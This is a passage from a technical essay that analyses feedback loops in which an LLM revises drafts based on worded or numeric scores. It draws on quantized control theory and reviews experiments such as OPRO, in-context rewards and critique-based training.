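Brockett and Liberzon (2000), in *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems*, reached a similar result for coarse measurements. They give the example of a temperature sensor that can report only "normal", "too high" or "too low". Such a sensor can be enough if the controller can adjust its thresholds, widening them until it locates the temperature and then narrowing them step by step. The fixed meaning of the weakest word therefore limits a worded loop more than the size of its vocabulary does. A prompt could ask for "half as big a change as last time",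 but a designer would have to test whether the model halves its step.

If the steps can't shrink over time, the table can at least have narrow rows near the target and much wider ones far away. *Data-Driven Superstabilization of Linear Systems under Quantization* (2023) describes a logarithmic version of this idea, in which the rounding error is never more than a fixed fraction of the value. Applied to the example, the rule for safe steps allows each row to end at three times the error where it starts:

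| Size of error | Step | Largest error left |
|---|---|---|
| over 3, up to 9 | 6 | 3 |
| over 9, up to 27 | 18 | 9 |
| over 27, up to 81 | 54 | 27 |

Three words then bring any error of up to 81 points inside the stopping zone within three revisions. A table with equal rows would need 13 words to do it in one revision. But the steps in the three-word table are as large as they can safely be, so they leave no margin. If the weakest word moved the draft by 7 points instead of 6, errors between 3 and 4 points would cycle forever.

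### Steps that shrink near a limit

The calculations so far assume that each word moves the draft by the same amount everywhere on the scale. In Tabach's experiment, Haiku's changes became smaller as the starting share rose, and a loop with that kind of model can become very slow. Suppose the model starts from the intended steps of 5, 15 and 30 points but multiplies each increase by the fraction of the scale that remains above the draft. At a level of 70, 30% of the scale remains, so "considerably more" adds 9 points instead of 30.

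Moving the original target and start up the scale by 30 points gives a target of 93 and a start of 70. With full steps, the levels would be 70, 100 and 95, and the loop would stop after two revisions. With shrinking steps, the levels are 70, 79, 82.2 and 84.8, and then each "slightly" adds less than a point. The loop needs 12 revisions, so a program that allowed only five would return a draft nearly 7 points short of the target.

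A program could use a stronger word when progress slows, but in Tabach's experiment, several strong words produced no change near the limit. If the model leaves the draft unchanged, the program calculates the same error and sends the same word again, so the loop stays stuck outside the stopping zone without oscillating.

### A noisy judge

Suppose instead that the steps stay fixed but the judge's scores vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 3 points. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that the program accepts a draft is:

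| True level | Distance from target | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2 | 58% |
| 58 | 5 | 25% |
| 70 | 7 | 9% |

The program sends back a good draft at 65 about four times in ten. When the loop is cycling between 58 and 70, the noise will eventually make one of these drafts look acceptable and end the cycle. The program's log then shows a successful run, although the draft is 5 or 7 points off. A designer can detect this by rescoring the final drafts.

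Noise in a single reading can also determine whether the loop succeeds or starts to cycle. The first error of 23 is only half a point above the boundary for "considerably", so noise makes the program pick "moderately" about 43% of the time. With the 12-point steps, the draft then moves to 52 and usually on to 64.

Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation. The chance of accepting the draft at 65 rises to 75%, and the chance of accepting the draft at 58 falls to 9%. But averaging doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. If the judge always scores 5 points too high, the program aims for a true level of 58.

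### Changing the wrong draft

The program calculates the error from the latest draft, but a prompt may contain both that draft and the original. If the model applies the word to the original, the loop fails even with steps of the intended size. The first revision takes the draft from 40 to 70. The program then asks for "slightly less formal", and the model applies this to the original, which gives 35. The error is now 28, so the program asks for "considerably more formal", and the model revises the original to 70 again. This cycle is 35 points wide, nearly three times as wide as the one the 12-point steps caused.

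The opposite mistake can occur when the program's instructions are relative to the original but the model applies them to the latest draft. After a draft scores 70, the program might send "moderately more formal" to get a score of 55, which is 15 points above the original. The model instead adds 15 points to the latest draft and produces 85. If the program then sends "slightly more formal", the model produces 90, so weaker requests move the drafts further from the target.

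Working from the original also keeps the loop from reaching the stopping zone, even when the model understands the request, because the three words can raise the first draft's score only to 45, 55 or 70. Working from the latest draft lets small steps add up. The simplest safeguard is to include only the latest draft and ask for a version "slightly less formal than the text below".

### Remedies tested on the same example

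The loop with steps of 12, 12 and 30 fails because its weakest step is too large. Here is how it behaves with different remedies, assuming an accurate judge and fixed steps for each word:

| Remedy | Levels | Final distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40, 70, 58, 70, 58, ... | never stops |
| tolerance of 6 points | 40, 70, 58 | 5 |
| add a phrase measured at 4 points | 40, 70, 66 | 3 |
| plan ahead with measured steps | 40, 52, 64 | 1 |
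| add a numeral that the model follows exactly | 40, 63 | 0 |
| add a numeral, but the model overshoots by half | 40, 74.5, 57.3, 65.9 | 2.9 |
| keep the best draft after four revisions | 40, 70, 58, 70, 58 | 5 |

A wider tolerance is the easiest change, and 6 points is the smallest that guarantees a stop from every starting level. *Control Synthesis for Practical Stabilization of Quantized Linear Systems* (Picasso and Bicchi, 2005) shows more generally that a controller that can move only in multiples of a fixed step can bring a system into a region one step wide around the target. Here the region is 12 points wide, which agrees with a tolerance of 6 points on either side. The drawback is that the program accepts less accurate drafts.

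Measuring the model's steps doesn't help by itself. A table with the correct values of 12, 12 and 30 still sends the draft from 40 to 70 and then into the cycle, because it contains no small step. But the designer can see from the measurements that the table needs a weaker phrase. The program can also use them to plan several revisions ahead, as one of Picasso and Bicchi's methods does. Two 12-point steps total 24, close to the original error of 23, so the program can ask for "slightly more formal" twice instead of "considerably more formal" once. If the steps shrink near a limit, the designer has to measure them at several levels.

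A numeral beside the word, such as "slightly less formal (7 points lower)", makes the requested step shrink with the error. If the model moves the draft by k times the requested amount, then:

new error = (1 − k) × error

The error shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2, so the model can make only half the requested change, or overshoot it by half, and still reach the target. This tolerates much more inaccuracy than a fixed step does, but only if the model responds to the numeral. If it responds to the word instead and still moves 12 points, the cycle continues.

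Keeping the best draft limits the error but doesn't end the cycle, so the program also needs a maximum number of revisions. The two errors in the cycle add up to 12 points, so the smaller one is at most 6, or half a step. *Subgradient Methods* (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008) gives the same bound for a method that minimizes a quantity by moving a fixed distance each time. Because a fixed move can make the result worse, users of the method commonly record the best point so far. Smaller steps give a more accurate result but take longer.

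When the judge is noisy, the draft with the best score may have scored well by chance. The program can reduce this risk by scoring the few best drafts several more times before choosing one.

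## Experiments that return scores to models as text

A researcher could test a verbal feedback loop directly by scoring a draft, returning the score to the model once as a number and once as an intensity word, and comparing the drafts it writes next. A brief search of preprints found no such experiment, so the studies below are indirect evidence. In them, a model receives scores, verdicts or critiques, mostly to help it solve problems or write better prompts.

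These studies differ in the format of the score, the amount of information that comes with it, and whether the researchers train the model's weights (its learned parameters) or only change its prompt. Often several of these vary at once. Most of the studies also aim for the highest possible score, whereas a program with a target such as a formality of 63 can overshoot it. These experiments therefore can't show whether a feedback loop would settle at the target or cycle around it.

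### Lists of earlier attempts with their scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a loop that searches for better prompts. One model writes a short instruction, such as "Let's solve the problem." A second model answers grade-school math questions with that instruction added, and the program records the share it gets right. The program then shows the first model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, and prompts it to write a new one that scores as high as possible.

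The starting instruction gave 60.8% accuracy on new questions. The best one the loop found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", gave 80.2%. These models are long outdated, but a control in which the model wrote 50 instructions in a single step is still useful. None of the 50 did better than the starting instruction, while the loop found one with 76.3% accuracy by its fifth step, after about 40 attempts.

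A list of scores can show a direction of improvement that a single score can't. In a simpler test, models had to find two hidden numbers from the errors of earlier guesses. When the error fell as the guesses went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next.

Yang and colleagues also varied how the prompt showed the scores. One version rounded accuracies to whole percentages, another sorted them into 20 steps, and a third listed the instructions in order without scores. The paper concludes from the resulting curves that scores help, but it doesn't say how much the coarser steps cost. The loss may have been small, because the accuracies were imprecise anyway. For the math questions, each came from about 260 answers, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points at an accuracy of 70%. Rounding to steps of 5 points adds a typical error of only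 1.4. (Every instruction faced the same questions, so comparisons between instructions were more precise than this suggests.)

Even in the version without scores, the program used the scores to select the 20 best instructions and put them in order, so the test shows what numerals add to a ranked list. The loop also did better with the best instructions last than with them first or in random order. Smaller models may benefit less from such a list. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found only limited benefits with them.

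### Numeric rewards, true and false

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights fixed and put every earlier response into the prompt, each with its numeric score after the word "Reward". They alternately asked the model for a response different from all earlier ones and for the best response it could write based on the high-scoring ones.

One test used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 played the game and scored its own steps from 0 to 3 for how likely they were to lead to 24. Given 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, it solved 90% of them at least once. The rate was 49% with 50 independent attempts, 47% with Self-Refine and 44% with Reflexion. The last two methods return written advice to the model.

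Song and colleagues describe this as essentially a comparison between scalar feedback, meaning a single number, and verbal feedback, but the methods differed in more than format. The model scored each step, so the numbers also showed where an attempt had gone wrong. Self-Refine didn't use those scores, and only the numeric method alternated between the two instructions.

The advantage was also less consistent on other models. In the paper's results for four open models on three tasks, the numeric method was ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, tied for first in three and behind Self-Refine in two, one of them by a single question on a 30-question mathematics exam. The paper nevertheless reports that the numeric method consistently beat the written ones in all settings.

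The numbers themselves seem to have helped, since performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards or set them all to zero. In another test, the model had to write abstracts for papers published after its training, so it couldn't know the real text. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that an attempt covered. It kept rising over 200 attempts, while the other methods' scores leveled off, but this kind of score can also rise because a text gets longer.

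A more recent set of controls suggests the opposite. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 9B its earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks. The prompts showed true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or rewards flipped so that the best attempt had the lowest number. All four versions did clearly better than attempts made without any history, and their improvement curves were close together. On the programming problems, flipping the rewards reduced performance only slightly, and it stayed well above the baseline. The researchers report that the pattern held even when the prompt told the model to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards.

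They then showed six models the same five attempts for each problem and varied only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, they classified 14 as sensitive to the reward because true rewards beat flipped rewards, random rewards and no history. Another 133 improved without meeting that standard, and 213 didn't improve. The count of 14 probably understates the effect of rewards, so the similar curves are better evidence. If rewards made no difference and ties were rare, true rewards would still do best in at least a third of the 147 cases that improved. They did so in 10%, which suggests many ties, and the classification treats a tie as insensitivity.

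The model seemed mainly to imitate the attempts in its prompt. Without any history, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. When the prompt showed those attempts without rewards, the share rose to 34.3%. It was 30.5% with true rewards and about 27% when every attempt was labeled with a zero. Telling the model to try a different direction left the share at about 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising the share of programs that matched that attempt from 3.0% to 13.2%.

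In steering, a prompt full of overly formal drafts may make the next draft too formal as well, even if each earlier draft has a bad score. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the share of copies fell to about 12%.

The two groups used different models and tasks. GPT-4.1 may make better use of rewards than the small and mid-sized models in Kwon's experiments, and a separate reward for each step is more useful than one for a whole program. A designer can check whether the scores matter in a particular loop by reversing them for a few runs. If the drafts improve just as much, the model isn't relying on the scores, and changing their format is unlikely to help much.

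### A bare verdict against a critique

A low score often has several possible causes. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads fantasy and adventure books. One system recommends books on finance, and another recommends fantasy books the person has already read. Both get the same low reward, but the first needs to change genre and the second needs to find new titles. A critique can identify the specific fault, which a verdict such as "incorrect" leaves out.

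*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference while training Llama 3.1 8B. Llama answers a question, a much larger model criticizes the answer, and Llama tries again. The researchers wanted to improve Llama's first answers, since users often won't supply a critique. One of their methods, self-distillation, trains Llama to give the revised answer on the first try. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, it raised first-answer accuracy to 80%, compared with 35% for ordinary training on both attempts.

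In a further test, the researchers replaced each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". Full critiques generally led to better first and second answers than these verdicts, both on the puzzles and on competition mathematics. Under ordinary training, however, the two did about equally well on first-answer accuracy on the puzzles. The researchers explain that without self-distillation, neither kind of feedback has much influence on an answer the model gives before receiving any.

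Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared three levels of detail. They started with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B whose training on numeric rewards had stopped helping. It failed 29% of its training questions in all four tries. The researchers asked it to revise those answers after one of three critiques: a statement that the solution was incorrect, the same statement with the right answer, or a step-by-step review. They also used each type in a training method called Critique-GRPO, which learns from both the first answers and the revisions:

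| Feedback | Failed questions solved by revising | Average after training, Qwen 2.5 7B | Average after training, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| numeric rewards only | not tested | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "incorrect" | 7.05% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "incorrect" and the right answer | 6.88% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| step-by-step review | 55.37% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The detailed review has a very large advantage in the first column of results. Adding the right answer didn't help the model revise, which is surprising because the model could have copied it to get a correct final answer, unless the researchers excluded copies. The model may not have been able to work out how to apply the extra information.

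The verdict in that column was also very weak feedback. The researchers had selected questions the model always got wrong, so the message was always "incorrect" and gave the model no information beyond a request to try again. The same may be true of the sentences in the Llama experiment, since its default setup ended the exchange once an answer was correct. An intensity word that varies with the score would give the model more information.

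After training, the differences between the critiques were much smaller, and language alone doesn't account for them. In a breakdown for Qwen 2.5, adding language feedback raised the average by 0.6 points, selecting better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to unfamiliar but correct revisions added 3.1. The last two steps use revisions that the critiques produced, so the 0.6 points understates language's contribution. A stronger critic can also pass on its own knowledge of the subject, but that can't be the whole explanation because Qwen3 improved by a similar amount when it criticized its own answers.

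*MulFeRL* (2026) likewise found that verdicts alone were much less effective than feedback that identifies the issue and a fix, both for training and for revising answers.

### Feedback that gives a direction

The instruction "slightly less formal" gives the model a direction, though it doesn't name a particular fault. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) uses coffee to illustrate the difference between feedback with and without a direction. "This coffee is too hot for me" gives a direction, while "The temperature is not quite right" identifies the quality that needs to change but not which way. A score of 4 out of 10 identifies neither the quality nor the direction.

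In experiments from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tried to find the lowest point of a hidden mathematical function with two inputs in at most ten steps. With only a list of earlier guesses and results, GPT-4 could make progress, while GPT-3.5 often failed. Both did better when the prompt also included the function's slope, which shows how to change each input. Telling the models which input to change, but not in which direction, also helped, especially GPT-4.

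A direction doesn't specify how far to move. GPT-4 ended further from the lowest point than GPT-3.5 did, and Nie and colleagues suggest this is because the models chose their own step sizes and had only ten steps.

One condition comes close to testing words against numbers. Instead of giving the model the slope, the researchers asked the same model to review its past guesses and scores and write advice on what to change. The advice contained no new information, yet it led to better guesses than the numbers alone, though it helped less than the real slope. Putting a score into words may therefore help in itself. But writing the advice took an extra call to the model, which gave it more opportunity to work on the problem. The advice also covered a whole history of attempts, whereas a conversion table only looks up one score.

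Nie and colleagues also tested a poem-writing task in which every line had to meet a target of 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables. The program reported each line's syllable count and whether it should go up or down. One model used this feedback to revise the instructions for a second model, which wrote the poems, and the instructions reliably improved. However, the program kept a new instruction only if it scored at least as well as the old one. Reflexion, the comparison method, had no such filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving a direction. None of the feedback used intensity words, such as "slightly" in "slightly fewer syllables".

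### The same score with more or less detail

*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of how presentation matters when the score stays fixed. Seven open models translated sentences from the British and German parliaments. An evaluator model scored each translation from 0 to 100 and commented on it. Another model then rewrote the comment in different styles, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. For example, a short version gave a score of 75/100, named two inaccurate phrases and asked for a revision, while the long version explained the same faults in a full paragraph.

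Translations revised after short feedback averaged 83.30 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 80.67 after long feedback. Short feedback was better for every combination of model and language pair, but mostly because it lowered quality less. The original translations averaged 83.46 on the larger set that the short-feedback examples came from. On a smaller sample, asking for a second version without feedback improved the translations by 0.39 points. Feedback can therefore seem to help when the model would have improved its output anyway, or it can lower quality by prompting unnecessary changes.

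Rewriting a comment also had an effect of its own, since the revised translations were 1.87 points worse than with the original comment even when the rewriting model kept close to its wording. When evaluators wrote short or long comments directly, the advantage of short ones shrank to 1.15 points, though on a different mix of models and languages.

More detail helped in Zhang's experiment but hurt here, perhaps because Zhang's model had to fix wrong answers, while many of the translations were already good and easy to make worse.

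Liu and colleagues never replaced the number with a word, and they did not test the score alone. However, their checks show how wording can distort the level it is meant to convey. An evaluator gave one translation 95/100 with a minor stylistic reservation, and a rewrite in a more negative tone made the assessment sound unfavorable overall. Of 12 negative rewrites they checked, only 7 fully preserved the original judgment.

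### Training on words, and the case for numbers

Reinforcement learning normally requires a numeric score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes training without one. Its feedback-conditional policy learns to write responses that fit a given piece of feedback, first from stored examples and then from new responses. This resembles SteerLM but uses sentences instead of labels from 0 to 4. The method is meant to let the model combine ideas from different comments. For example, a model that has learned from "clear but too long" and "short but confusing" might write a response that is both clear and short.

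Similar training could give "slightly too formal" a precise meaning for one model, but it wouldn't show how a model without that training responds to the phrase. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also warns that a model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones.

The main argument for verbal feedback is that a single number discards information. Zhang and colleagues quantify this for a solution with L steps and S options per step. If a program reveals only whether the whole solution is right, finding a correct one takes about S^L attempts in the worst case. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time, which takes about S × L attempts. With five steps and ten options per step, that is 50 attempts instead of 100,000.

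This advantage comes from locating the error, whether the feedback uses words or numbers. A model that knows what the number stands for gets the same information from a bare "3" as from "The first error is in step 3."

Numbers also have practical advantages. The survey *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (2021) notes that they are easier to build into training, although they contain less information than language. Programs can also compare and add them. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) describes a translation system whose developers averaged users' ratings of one to five stars. Comments such as "too stiff in the opening" and "a bit wordy" would have to be turned into numbers before anyone could average them. A loop also needs a score, or at least a ranking, to decide which draft to keep.

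Many systems use both written feedback and numeric scores. Chen and colleagues have a simulated user explain what is wrong with a recommendation, and the model uses the explanation to suggest something else. Training then uses numeric rewards for the original and revised suggestions.

### "Slightly better" and "0.62"

The success of rich critiques might seem to favor worded scores, but the main comparisons changed other things as well:

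| Comparison | Format | Information | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO with and without scores | numerals or none | differs | no |
| true, flipped and random rewards | numerals throughout | differs | no |
| numeric rewards and Reflexion | differs | differs | no |
| revising after "incorrect" or a critique | words throughout | differs | not during the test |
| training with "incorrect" or critiques | words throughout | differs | yes |
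| past scores alone or with advice based on them | differs | same, with an extra model call | no |
| short and long translation feedback | numeral in both | detail differs | no |

"Slightly better" is a rounded score. It doesn't identify a fault, locate it or suggest a fix, as a useful critique would. The argument that numbers discard information applies to it even more strongly, because rounding discards more. The phrase could still work better than a number if the model responds more reliably to words than to numerals, but none of these experiments tests that.

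The two phrases also differ in meaning. "Slightly better" could mean that the latest draft has improved, or it could be a request for a small improvement. "0.62" is a level, and it implies no direction unless the model has been given the target. A fair comparison would give the same direction in both formats.

For example, if a draft scores 62 for formality and the target is 70, the program could send one of three requests:

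- "8 points more formal"
- "5 points more formal", if 5 is the step that "slightly" stands for in the conversion table
- "slightly more formal"

Comparing the results of the first two requests would show how much rounding worsens them, and comparing the last two would show the effect of using a word. A fourth group of drafts, revised after only a request to try again, would show how much the model changes a draft without a score.
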